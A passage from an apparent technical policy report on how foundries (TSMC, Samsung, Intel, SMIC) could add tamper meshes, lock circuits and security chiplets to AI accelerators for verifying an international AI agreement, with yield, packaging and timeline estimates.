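A security die underneath an accelerator would not block heat in the same way, though the accelerator's power would have to pass through it. AMD's 750-watt MI300X, launched in December 2023, already has this structure. TSMC bonds its compute dies directly onto larger base dies, and the stacks then go onto a CoWoS interposer with eight memory stacks. A guarantee processor inside such a base die would need no new attachment.

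TSMC started volume production of 3-nanometre SoIC stacks in 2025 and is developing a second generation for N2 and later processes. It hasn't published yields for this work, so AMD's commercial success is the best public evidence that direct bonding is reliable.

### Getting heat out of an enclosure

A chip-scale enclosure under the cooler must conduct all the chip's heat. At the B200's heat flow of 75 watts per square centimetre, a copper lid 1 millimetre thick would add about 2 °C. The lid needs a soft material to fill the tiny gaps between it and the chip. A layer 0.05 millimetres thick with a conductivity of 5 watts per metre-kelvin would add another 7.5 °C.

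That total rise of 9.4 °C would make a chip running at 85 °C wear out about 1.8 times as fast, according to the ageing formula used earlier with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts. The operator could prevent this by using colder coolant or running the chip more slowly, but both have drawbacks. If the package already has a lid, replacing it with the enclosure could avoid most of the temperature rise.

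The sensing layer then needs an electrical insulator that conducts heat. At a 2025 conference, TSMC showed aluminium nitride films less than half a micrometre thick, with a thermal conductivity of up to 100 watts per metre-kelvin through the film. Half a micrometre of this material would add less than 0.01 °C under a B200's cooler, compared with 75 °C for the 20-micrometre polymer layer in the earlier example. TSMC developed the films to spread heat inside stacked chips and has not proposed them for tamper sensors. A mesh between two such films is still one of the more promising designs for the back of an accelerator, if the films stick well and have few pinholes.

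An enclosure around the cooler has no such limit on thickness, but it needs openings for the coolant. Removing 1,200 watts with water that warms by 10 °C takes about 1.7 litres a minute. At 1 metre a second, the pipe would need to be 6 millimetres wide, which is wide enough for a thin probe to fit through. Air cooling needs much larger openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam with no straight path inside and using radio waves to check that nobody has changed the foam's shape. They think a similar barrier might work for liquid.

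Cooling parts also need repairs. Patel and colleagues reported that leaking couplings were among the early problems with Blackwell racks. They also wrote that Nvidia recommends keeping at least one tray in each rack in reserve because the hardware is unreliable. In a 72-accelerator rack with four accelerators per tray, one tray holds almost 6% of the accelerators. An enclosure around one package could leave the couplings outside, but a sealed rack would need either enough spares to run for years or an inspector present at every repair.

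### Packaging capacity

Packaging has become a bottleneck for AI chips, which makes any optional step more expensive than its materials and labour suggest.

| Technology | Capacity and plans | Reported yield |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | Growing by more than 80% a year through 2027 | Above 98% at 5.5 reticles |
| SoIC | Growing by more than 80% a year through 2027 | None published |
| EMIB | No published total; Microsoft signed as a customer in November 2026 | About 90% for EMIB-T |

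TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Press estimates in 2025 put its CoWoS capacity at around 75,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. A year of 80% growth would bring that to about 135,000, which is only a rough guide to current capacity.

Intel's capacity is even less clear. Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, reports that Microsoft will use EMIB for its own Azure chips, but the companies gave no chip name, production date or price. The deal suggests that a designer who can't get enough CoWoS capacity has another option, though they would have to redesign and requalify the package to switch.

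Scarce packaging capacity raises the cost of adding a security chiplet. A wafer holds roughly 16 interposers of Blackwell's size, enough for accelerators worth about $480,000 in total at the assumed price. If the chiplet made the interposer slightly larger, so that only 15 fitted, output would fall by 6% and the maker would lose $30,000 in sales per wafer, far more than the price of a few small chips. If attaching the chiplet added 5% to the time each wafer spent on the busiest machine, the whole line would produce about 5% less.

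TSMC could buy more machines, but a line set up for a security chiplet might stand idle if the customer's orders fell. Setting up the line might also disrupt production. In 2024, TSMC was converting CoWoS-S lines to CoWoS-L while also building a new factory, and Patel and colleagues expected the conversion to make output uneven.

An enclosure would probably avoid most of this competition, because a packaging company could attach it after the interposer is finished, in the same stage as the lid, on machines that are not the bottleneck. An order of 100,000 accelerators would still need about 6,250 CoWoS wafers, plus enough to replace any packages damaged as workers attached the enclosure. Inspectors would have to watch the unprotected packages until the enclosure was attached, as they would with a coating applied outside the foundry.

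## SMIC: adding steps without extreme-ultraviolet lithography

An AI agreement that included China would need governance features in Chinese accelerators as well as in Nvidia's. Without them, a Chinese developer could move undeclared work to domestic chips, and the United States would have little reason to accept limits on its own companies. Huawei designs the leading Chinese accelerators, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on SMIC to make their processor dies. Export controls keep extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China, so SMIC needs more steps than TSMC to print each of its finest layers.

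The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship, but enough for eight clusters of 110,000 H100-equivalents each.

### What teardowns show and what analysts estimate

SMIC's two most advanced processes in production are N+2, a 7-nanometre-class process, and its successor N+3. Teardowns of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip don't support placing N+3 in the 5-nanometre class, as some descriptions do. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, calculated 113 million transistors per square millimetre from their measurements, slightly more than TSMC's N6 and well short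 of the roughly 138 million they treat as equal to TSMC's N5.

A teardown can't reveal yield or capacity, and outside estimates of both vary widely. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) calls N+2 China's most stable advanced process and puts N+3's yield at around 20%. Tom's Hardware gives the same figure for accelerators SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report on China's output.

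| Quantity | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| N+3 yield | About 20% (December 2025) | TrendForce |
| Yield of Cambricon's accelerators | About 20% | Tom's Hardware |
| Chinese output at 7 nm and below | Under 20,000 wafers, probably per month (February 2026) | Nikkei, via TrendForce |
| SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
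| Ascend production | 800,000 in 2025, 1.5 million in 2026 | Epoch AI |

The 20% yield figure for N+3 is given without a die size, and the number of wafers Huawei needs depends heavily on that size. Epoch AI expects about 1.07 million of this year's accelerators to be Ascend 950s, each with two N+3 dies of roughly 4 square centimetres. A wafer holds about 143 such dies. If 20% of them worked, Huawei would need around 6,200 wafers a month, which fits either capacity estimate. But if the 20% referred to a phone chip of 1.4 square centimetres, the Poisson formula would give a yield of 1% on the Ascend die, and Huawei would need about 124,000 wafers a month. So the 20% probably describes a large die, unless Huawei sells many dies with faulty units switched off or falls far short of Epoch AI's estimate.

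TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 yields would be too low to make dies as large as those in accelerators. Huawei seems to have designed around this problem. The older Ascend 910C, many of whose dies reportedly came from TSMC, has two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres each. In an example by Epoch AI, a phone chip yields 70%, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, shrinking the die from 6.65 to 4 square centimetres would raise its yield from 18% to 35%.

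### Printing wires finer than the machine can resolve

SMIC prints its fine layers with deep-ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The smallest pitch (the distance from one wire to the next) that a single exposure can print is

P = 2 × k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, about 1.35 for the best of these machines, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and in practice stays above about 0.28. The limit is therefore about 80 nanometres, but N+3's finest wires have a pitch of 32.5.

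To get there, SMIC appears to use self-aligned quadruple patterning:

1. Print temporary ridges 130 nanometres apart.
2. Coat them with an even film, then etch the film off the flat surfaces so that it remains only on the sides of the ridges.
3. Remove the ridges. Each leaves two thin walls, so the pitch is now 65 nanometres.
4. Treat those walls as new ridges and repeat steps 2 and 3, which halves the pitch to 32.5 nanometres.
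5. Expose and etch the wafer again, often several times, to cut the long lines into separate wires.
6. Print the vias, also in several exposures if they are close together.

Double patterning goes straight from step 3 to the cuts and vias. An EUV machine can print lines much finer than 80 nanometres in one exposure, so it avoids many of these steps.

Every step adds its own error. If the film is slightly too thick or thin, the final wires come out uneven, and Ahmad and Wagner found widths alternating between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres. The cuts and vias must also line up with wires from earlier exposures. If each of n steps lines up with the one before it, and each has an independent error e, the typical total error is

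E = e × √n

According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, the Dutch company ASML can't sell China machines that align layers to better than 1.5 nanometres, though its best machines align them to less than 1. Over four steps, a 1.5-nanometre error grows to 3 nanometres. That is almost a third of the gap between N+3's finest wires, which is about 10 nanometres, but less than 5% of a 64-nanometre gap.

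Each extra exposure or etch also adds a chance for particles to ruin a die. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs N+3's complete mask set, but the details are sold to subscribers, so there is no public count of the exposures each wafer needs.

### A coarse mesh and a fine one

Only the lowest wiring layers need this treatment. Ahmad and Wagner measured the pitch of every layer in the Kirin 9030 and inferred the patterning of the lowest three from the shapes of the wires. The other entries in the patterning column follow from the 80-nanometre limit.

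| Wiring layers in N+3 | Pitch | Likely patterning | Suitability for a tamper mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 32.5 nm | Quadruple | Poor: full of local wiring and very hard to print |
| M1–M3 | 38–44 nm | Double | Poor, for the same reasons |
| M4–M6 | 80–82 nm | Single, near the limit | Possible, but signals need the space |
| M7–M11 | 128–148 nm | Single | Good: easy to print, with narrow gaps |
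| M12–M13 | 1,920 and 4,600 nm | Single, on older machines | Poor: an ion beam can dig between the wires |

A mesh would most naturally go in an additional layer like M7 to M11, just below the two thick ones. SMIC already makes five such layers on every Kirin 9030 wafer. Ahmad and Wagner note that the number of upper layers varies by design, so SMIC's design kit may already let customers add one. In that case, the mesh would need an extra mask but no new process module. However, an accelerator's upper wiring probably differs from a phone chip's because it has to carry far more current.

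A mesh with a 128-nanometre pitch takes two exposures, one for the wires and one for the vias. A mesh with a 32.5-nanometre pitch might take seven: one for the ridges, three for the cuts and three for the vias. If each exposure adds 0.005 fatal defects per square centimetre, the figure used earlier for a mature mesh layer, the coarser mesh would ruin 3.9% of otherwise good Ascend dies and the finer mesh would ruin 13%.

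The real difference would be larger, because smaller particles can bridge narrower gaps. In a common model, the number of particles above a given size falls with the square of that size, so wires four times as close together would be vulnerable to about 16 times as many particles. The fine mesh would also need more time on imported machines that SMIC can't easily replace. There is little reason to go finer than gaps of 64 nanometres, which are already a serious obstacle to someone digging several micrometres down through the wiring.

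The lock circuits described earlier need no added layer. At the density Ahmad and Wagner calculated, 10,000 lock blocks totalling 400 million transistors would occupy at least 3.5 square millimetres, or about 0.9% of an Ascend 950 die. Even at 0.4 defects per square centimetre, defects in that area would ruin only 1.4% of otherwise good dies.

### Memory and design kits

Rewritable memory is harder to get. In 2017 the American company Crossbar announced samples of its resistive memory on SMIC's 40-nanometre process. A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a one-megabit resistive memory on a 14-nanometre process in 2021, but that was a research chip. Hikstor, a company in Hangzhou, has developed magnetic memory on its own pilot line. There seems to be no public sign of resistive or magnetic memory on SMIC's N+2 or N+3 processes.

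SMIC's commercial experience with specialty memory is mostly on older processes. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that AI-related demand for specialty memory and controller chips grew faster than SMIC expected in the third quarter. *中芯国际Q3超预期 AI配套芯片拉动成熟制程供不应求* (CFi.CN, 2026) links this demand to SMIC's older processes and reports that SMIC was using 97.3% of its total capacity. Making a separate security chip on one of those processes is technically plausible, but it would compete for space on production lines that are nearly full.

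Antifuses should need no new mask on N+2 or N+3, but finding a supplier for the finished block is difficult. The United States has restricted exports to SMIC since December 2020, and Taiwan added SMIC and Huawei to its own control list in June 2025, so Synopsys and eMemory would probably need licences to supply one. A Chinese supplier could develop a block instead, but would have to run the test chips and lifetime tests that took eMemory 12 to 18 months at TSMC. Huawei may already have its own fuses or antifuses for checking firmware.

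Identity circuits based on SRAM would be easier. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest memory cell is only about a quarter larger than the one on TSMC's N3E, so a key would still take up very little space. Someone would have to check on real chips that the cells start up consistently enough.

According to TrendForce, at least seven Chinese companies design for N+2, including Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. SMIC must therefore share the design kit with several domestic customers. The kit for N+3 may offer less choice than TSMC's. Ahmad and Wagner found only one family of standard logic cells in the Kirin 9030, whereas TSMC's N6 offers two. They suggest that the difference is due to SMIC's smaller customer base and limited domestic design software.

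There is no public sign that foreign designers can get either kit. An international team could write a lock circuit as code and hand it to Huawei to lay out, but it couldn't design a mesh or check the finished layout without SMIC's files. Any agreement that relied on a jointly designed feature would have to specify who may see those files.

### Packaging in China

China is stronger in packaging than in lithography. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and the memory maker YMTC already joins wafers by direct copper bonding. According to Epoch AI, most tools for thinning, aligning and bonding wafers face few or no export controls, but export controls do cover the tools that fill vertical connections through the silicon with metal.

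A guarantee processor might not need an extra chiplet. An unconfirmed image of one version of the Ascend 950 shows what look like separate input/output dies beside the two processor dies. If data leaving the package passes through these dies, they would be a natural place for a circuit that monitors that data, and they might not need SMIC's finest process.

If the designer does add a chiplet, late failures would waste high-bandwidth memory, which is very scarce in China. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of earlier Ascend packages worked. If each had ten attachments, as a 910C with two processor dies and eight memory stacks would, that implies a success rate of 97.8% per attachment. An eleventh attachment at the same rate would spoil 2.2% of the good packages, or about 33,000 out of 1.5 million accelerators. On a line as good as TSMC's, it would spoil about 3,000.

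Huawei is also developing LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies bonded face to face. It plans to use the technique first in phone chips in 2026 and then in the Ascend series in 2030. Much of the wiring would sit between two layers of silicon, which should make it harder to probe, and Huawei would gain experience it could use to bond a security die. But heat and yield are much harder problems on a large accelerator than on a phone chip.

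### Tools, spare parts and servicing

Export controls affect a security layer partly by delaying equipment. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026) reports that some of SMIC's equipment orders now take more than 24 months to arrive. If the mesh needed a new machine, waiting for it could take longer than developing the layer.

For SMIC, servicing existing lithography machines may matter more than buying new ones. The MATCH Act, introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would stop exports of immersion lithography machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese companies. It would also ban allied firms from maintaining the machines already there, which The Next Web says would affect every advanced and near-advanced chip factory in China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. An amendment published by the House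 Rules Committee (2026) in June describes a licence requirement for servicing, which could be milder than a ban if officials granted enough licences.

Without regular maintenance, a lithography machine gradually loses accuracy. The finest layers would suffer first, and a coarse mesh would be among the last to fail. The mesh might not need an imported machine, because heise online says China's own lithography systems are suitable for processes down to 28 nanometres. The finest wires in a 28-nanometre process have a pitch of about 90 nanometres, which is finer than the mesh's 128 nanometres.

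TrendForce reports that SMIC's switch to domestic tools and parts is already making its production lines less stable. A new etching machine could also shift a mesh's normal reading, so engineers would have to repeat at least some of the qualification.

### State direction and scarce wafers

The Chinese government could get a feature adopted faster than customer demand would. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Hua Hong group, China's second-largest foundry, because the government told it to. If Beijing can make a foundry share its most valuable processes with a competitor, it can probably make one add a wiring layer. Huawei's dominance also helps, because its decision alone would cover most Chinese accelerators. Unfamiliar materials could be tried at the memory maker JHICC, which TrendForce describes as a test base where Chinese firms run new equipment and materials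 on a working production line.

The main argument against quick adoption is that the same government wants more chips. Nikkei's sources say it aims to raise advanced output to 100,000 wafers within one or two years. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. An immature mesh with 0.05 defects per square centimetre would ruin 18% of otherwise good Ascend dies. Political pressure doesn't remove defects, and American Affairs reports that pressure on SMIC to make Huawei's most advanced designs has often led to low and inconsistent yields.

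How much the lost dies would matter depends on what limits production. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) identifies the limit as SMIC's wafer supply, while Epoch AI thinks the tightest limit on Huawei is high-bandwidth memory. If wafers are the limit, losing 18% of the dies would mean about 190,000 fewer Ascend 950s for Huawei this year. If memory is the limit and SMIC has wafers to spare, Huawei could replace the dies and lose only money. Both limits could apply at once, with Huawei short of memory and smaller designers short of wafers. Epoch AI expects memory supply to improve by 2028, which would make each good die more valuable.

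A mature coarse mesh would ruin only 2–4% of good dies, so scarcity is a stronger argument against adding the mesh to every chip immediately than against using it at all. SMIC could start with a small share of its wafers and wait for the defect density to fall. Hua Hong would have to repeat much of that work in its own factory.

A government that can order SMIC to add a mesh can also order it to leave the mesh out of some chips, which is a problem for the other parties to an agreement. Teardowns offer a partial check. Two companies measured N+3's wiring from phones that anyone could buy, and inspectors could do the same with accelerators chosen at random from working data centres. If 1% of the chips lacked a mesh, examining about 230 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one without it. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950, those 230 chips would cost about $4.6 million.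 But a teardown can't easily show whether the detector connected to the mesh works, so inspectors would also need to run trial attacks on some of the chips while they were powered on.

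## Which foundries could build which features, and how soon

SMIC could probably add a coarse mesh to an accelerator well before it could offer rewritable memory on the same die. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are also much further along with some features than others, mostly because of what their customers have been willing to buy.

### Who paid, and what slipped

| Case | Who paid | What buyers got | Process underneath | What slipped |
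|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antifuse memory at TSMC | eMemory, the supplier | Storage for keys and settings | Recent, already in production | One qualification, by about a quarter |
| Magnetic memory at TSMC | TSMC | A replacement for flash | About seven years old | Automotive qualification, by about two years |
| Coating and backside shield | Philips; CEA-Leti | Protection only | Test chips | Neither seems to have reached production |
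| Backside power | Intel | Faster, denser chips | Old transistors first, then new ones | Volume production, by at least a year |
| Blackwell's package | Nvidia and TSMC | A much faster accelerator | Mature transistors, new package | Production, by two to three months |
| Stacked cache | AMD and TSMC | Faster processors | Mature 7 nm | Nothing in public |

Every module that reached production had buyers who wanted it for their own reasons, even if it didn't make the chip faster. Antifuse memory, for example, only stores data, but chip designers need somewhere to put their keys. The Philips coating and the CEA-Leti shield offered only protection, and apparently no chipmaker paid for the last stages of their development.

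Delays were shorter when most of the product was already proven. AMD stacked a small die on a mature one and could sell the processor without the stacked die if the stacking failed. Intel's long delay with backside power occurred on nodes that also introduced new transistors, though the backside wiring may have caused part of the delay. Companies rarely announce the modules they abandon, so these cases probably make new modules look quicker and safer than they are.

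### What each foundry can make now

In this table, "in production" and "qualified" describe the manufacturing step. There seems to be no public sign of a foundry making a complete governance feature of this kind for a leading AI accelerator.

| Class and example | TSMC | Samsung | Intel | SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits only: lock blocks | In production (N2) | In production (SF2, its 2 nm process) | In production (18A) | In production (N+3) |
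| Circuits only: antifuse memory | Qualified on an older node (N3P); in development (N2) | Qualified on an older node (18 nm memory chips) | In development (18A) | No public sign (N+2, N+3) |
| Extra mask layer: mesh over the whole die | No public sign (N2) | No public sign (SF2) | No public sign (18A) | No public sign (N+3) |
| Extra masks and a new film: rewritable memory | Qualified on an older node (16 nm); in development (5 nm) | Qualified on an older node (28 nm); in development (5 nm) | Qualified on an older node (22FFL) | No public sign (N+2, N+3) |
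| Special material: protective coating | No public sign (N2) | No public sign (SF2) | No public sign (18A) | No public sign (N+3) |
| Packaging step: extra chiplet | In production (dies down to 3 nm) | Qualified on an older node (14 nm) | In production (18A) | In production at Chinese packaging companies (N+3) |

The foundries can do more than the mesh row shows. All four routinely make fine wiring layers, and SMIC already has five that would suit a mesh. But designers still lack a published layer with its own rules and reliability data for this use.

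The status of Samsung's rewritable memory is somewhat unclear. Mertens reports that the 8-nanometre version meets the highest automotive reliability standards, but Samsung still describes the 14- and 8-nanometre versions on its website as processes it will complete. The website may be out of date. Samsung's packaging entry refers to an accelerator it made for the Chinese company Baidu from 2020.

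A designer who needs rewritable keys soon could combine two of TSMC's entries by putting a 16-nanometre security chip that contains magnetic memory in the same package as newer processor dies.

### TSMC has little room, and Samsung has low yield

TSMC's N2 process has been in volume production since the last quarter of 2025. In October Wei said its yield was good but gave no figure, according to 张. N2 rose from 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third (蘇, 2026, *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因*). At the reported price of about $30,000 a wafer, 8% of the quarter's $46.7 billion revenue would correspond to about 125,000 wafers, or roughly 40,000 a month. This estimate is slightly high because not all of TSMC's revenue comes from wafers.

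Customers want far more N2 capacity than TSMC has. Chang and Chao reported that by May TSMC had received about 25 finished N2 designs and had over 70 more customer projects in development. 鲍 reports in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* that people in the industry generally think N2 is booked until 2028. TSMC plans to more than double the annual capacity of the N2 family in 2027, but Wei said in July that the shortage of advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). Supply-chain sources cited in Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) say Nvidia and Apple hold most of TSMC's advanced capacity.

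Samsung has been easier to book but less reliable. 鲍 cites a Korean report that puts SF2's yield at about 30% in mid-2025, in the fifties by January 2026 and close to 60% by late September. In July, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) mentioned a market assumption that yield had already passed 60%. The September figure is probably the better guide because it is more recent and the same report gives earlier figures to compare it with.

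SF2's first product was a phone processor. If the 60% yield refers to a 1-square-centimetre chip, the Poisson formula gives 0.51 defects per square centimetre, and fewer than 2% of 8-square-centimetre dies would have no fatal defect. An accelerator on SF2 would therefore need smaller dies or many spare units. An immature mesh with 0.05 defects per square centimetre would add one defect for about every ten from other causes, and engineers would have to tell them apart unless they first studied the mesh on separate test wafers.

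Samsung's spare capacity may not last. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* that Samsung's foundry could be almost full by the end of 2026. Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, will make Tesla's AI5 chip on the 2-nanometre process, and Liang (2026) says in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that Broadcom may place orders too. Amazon and Google are also reportedly considering Samsung, according to Lee (2026) in *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*.

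Tesla is having both Samsung and TSMC make its AI5 chip. Elon Musk said the two versions would differ slightly because the companies turn designs into physical form differently. An accelerator maker that used two foundries would also need two versions of a mesh, each with its own qualification.

### What a foundry would gain

A mesh would bring a foundry very little money. At $30,000 a wafer, the 3% surcharge assumed earlier for a coating would bring in $3.2 million on an order of 100,000 accelerators. Development would use 375 wafers: four learning rounds of 25, a comparison of 100 with the mesh and 100 without, and three qualification lots of 25. On a fully booked line, each would replace a wafer TSMC could have sold, so TSMC would lose about $11 million in sales, before counting any salaries.

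New processes already reduce TSMC's gross margin, which fell from 67.7% to 66.4% in the third quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall to larger shipments of 2-nanometre chips. TSMC would have little reason to slow the same production lines by adding an optional security layer. Customers would also struggle to insist on one, because TSMC is using its bargaining power more openly, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026).

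Wei said that TSMC has no intention of leaving business to others, so it might agree to add the mesh if a large customer made that a condition of its order. Samsung and Intel have more to gain from such a customer, since TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter and Samsung had 5.9%. Either challenger might accept an unusual layer to win a big accelerator contract, but the designer would then take on the risk of a less proven process.

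Public money would probably influence the chip designer more than the foundry. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, so a $100 million subsidy would hardly affect its priorities. At the $30,000 price assumed earlier, an order of 100,000 accelerators is worth $3 billion to the designer and about $108 million to the foundry. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government promise access to export markets to designers that build in specified security features. This would cost no public money, but it would work only if designers expected later governments to keep the promise.

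### A timetable for one new mask layer

The table below covers a mesh on a node already in production. Its timeline starts when a foundry and an accelerator designer commit to the work.

| Stage | Months | Basis | What it can overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Specify the layer and draw test structures | 3–6 | Assumed | – |
| 2. Make the first test wafers | 3–5 | Normal time in the factory | – |
| 3. Yield learning | 6–12 | Four rounds | Stages 4 and 6 |
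| 4. Take the design kit from version 0.5 to 1.0 | 5–8 | Intel's 14A schedule | Stages 3 and 6 |
| 5. Stress-test the layer | 2–3 | 1,000 hours (42 days) plus preparation | Stage 6 |
| 6. Change the accelerator's design | 6–12 | Assumed | Stages 3–5, from version 0.9 of the kit |
| 7. Make the first accelerator wafers | 3–5 | Normal time in the factory | – |
| 8. Package and qualify the accelerator | 3–4 | Another 42 days, with package tests alongside | Early ramp, at the customer's risk |
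| 9. Ramp up production | 3–6 | Assumed | Stage 8, at the customer's risk |

If the companies did everything in sequence, they would need 34–61 months. They could cut that to 24–41 months, mostly by working on the kit and the accelerator's design during yield learning. Version 0.9 of the kit might be ready three months after version 0.5, as it was at Intel. The design would then take another 6–12 months, so stages 3 to 6 would last 9–15 months.

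The overlap could cause rework. If a late yield fix changed the thickness of the mesh wires, the designer would have to recheck the layout, and the foundry might have to repeat the stress test. One failed stress test would add about half a year, so a fair range is two to four years.

Completed projects suggest that the lower end of the range is possible. TSMC took about two years to qualify an automotive version of a working 3-nanometre process. Qualifying its 16-nanometre magnetic memory took about two years longer than it had hoped. Both projects had commercial buyers. A mesh is simpler than either, but the foundry would give it lower priority when assigning engineers.

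### How long the other features would take

A lock circuit needs only stages 6 to 9, which take 15–27 months. If the design depends on antifuse memory that isn't yet qualified on the node, the designer also has to allow time for qualification, which has taken eMemory 12–18 months from test chip. Design work can continue during that time, so the total becomes 21–33 months.

A security chiplet might take 17–32 months: 6–12 for design, 2–4 for wafers from an older process, 3–6 for trial packages and fixes, 3–4 for qualification and 3–6 for ramping up production.

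The time needed to add a special material is the hardest to estimate, because no foundry has put a tamper coating into leading-edge production. If finding a supplier, separating the tools and learning how the material fails added one to two years to the mask-layer estimate, the total would be three to six years. A packaging company that applied the coating to finished dies could probably be faster.

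| Feature | Time to volume production | If work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits only | 15–33 months | Spring 2028 to late 2029 |
| Packaging step | 17–32 months | Mid-2028 to late 2029 |
| Extra mask layer | 24–47 months | Early 2029 to late 2030 |
| Special material | 36–71 months | Early 2030 to late 2032 |

These ranges fit TSMC best, because much of the evidence comes from there, and they assume that TSMC makes the work a priority. TSMC's next nodes also limit the choice of dates. Customers are starting to commit designs to A14, so A14 is a poor place to add a new layer. TSMC plans to start mass production of the later A13 and A12 processes in 2029. If their design kits follow A14's schedule, the mesh would have to be in the draft design rules by about the end of 2027.

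Intel could aim for a variant of 18A, but it is only beginning to serve outside customers on that node, so the upper half of each range seems more likely. Samsung plans a 5-nanometre version of its rewritable memory for 2026 or 2027, so it might be the first to offer such memory on a newer process. Before adding a mesh to SF2, Samsung would need to find and remove many ordinary defects. SMIC could save several months on a mesh if its kit already lets customers add an upper wiring layer, but waiting for a new imported tool could add two years.

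### Replacing the chips already in use

Older accelerators would remain unprotected after the first protected one shipped. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. That includes one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older generation to stop being useful.

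Adding the two low numbers together, and the two high numbers together, gives the widest possible range for the total. If all values within each range were equally likely and the two were independent, the total would have a 90% chance of falling between 4.3 and 7.3 years.

To support the one-to-four-year figure, Petrie and Aarne say only that Nvidia keeps its schedules private and that some sources say major architectural changes take three years from design to rollout. The range fits circuits and chiplets well. A new mask layer would probably take at least two years, and a special material could take more than four.

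CNAS gave a similar estimate, that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical effort to develop adequate protection against tampering. The two estimates are not independent, because Onni Aarne co-wrote both reports.

Requiring the feature in all leading designs also lengthens the wait, because the requirement isn't met until the slowest designer finishes. Suppose that four designers each need between two and four years to add a mesh, with every time in that range equally likely and each designer's time independent of the others'. The slowest would take 3.6 years on average, compared with three for a typical designer. If they all waited for the same foundry, they would be more likely to finish together, but a problem there would delay all of them.

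The second part of the estimate depends on rapid growth. Petrie and Aarne take it from an analysis by Epoch AI, which found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every 10 months. If growth continues at that rate and every new chip has the feature, the unprotected share after t months is

s = 2^(−t/10)

The share is 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If the doubling time rose to 20 months, reaching those shares would take 5.4 and 7.8 years, and the whole estimate would be 6.4 to 11.8 years. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that slower growth would lengthen the wait.

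An AI agreement might itself cause that slowdown by limiting the supply of new accelerators or the size of training runs, which would keep old chips useful for longer. Even if old chips were a small share of the total, there could be many of them. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia will ship the equivalent of more than 22 million H100s in 2026 alone, enough for 200 clusters of 110,000. An agreement meant to prevent training at today's scale could not treat those chips as obsolete in 2030, so it would need to register them, retrofit them or take them out of service.

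With Petrie and Aarne's displacement figures, the ranges above become four to seven years for circuits or a packaging step, five to eight for a mask layer, and six to ten for a special material.

### What a government order could speed up

A government order could shorten the two to four years a mesh would take. Foundries can give urgent wafers priority at each machine. If that cut the time per mask layer from two days to one, an 80-layer wafer would be finished in 80 days instead of 160. With enough wafers, engineers could also test many fixes at once and might need two rounds of testing instead of four.

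An emergency schedule for a mesh might look like this:

- Two months to specify the layer.
- 80 days for the first test wafers.
- Three months for two rounds of learning, with design work alongside.
- 42 days for the stress test.
- 80 days for the first accelerator wafers.
- Two months for product and package tests.
- 80 days for the first volume wafers.

The total is about 16 months, about 11 of them in the factory or on test. Starting the volume wafers before the last tests finish would save roughly two months, but a failed test could mean scrapping the wafers.

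Engineers could shorten the 1,000-hour test by at most about a month by running it hotter. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, raising the temperature from 125 °C to 150 °C makes wear about 3.3 times as fast, so 300 hours would represent the same service life. Engineers would first have to know that the activation energy was right and that the extra heat didn't cause failures that would never happen in normal use. For a new kind of sensor, they wouldn't know either of these things.

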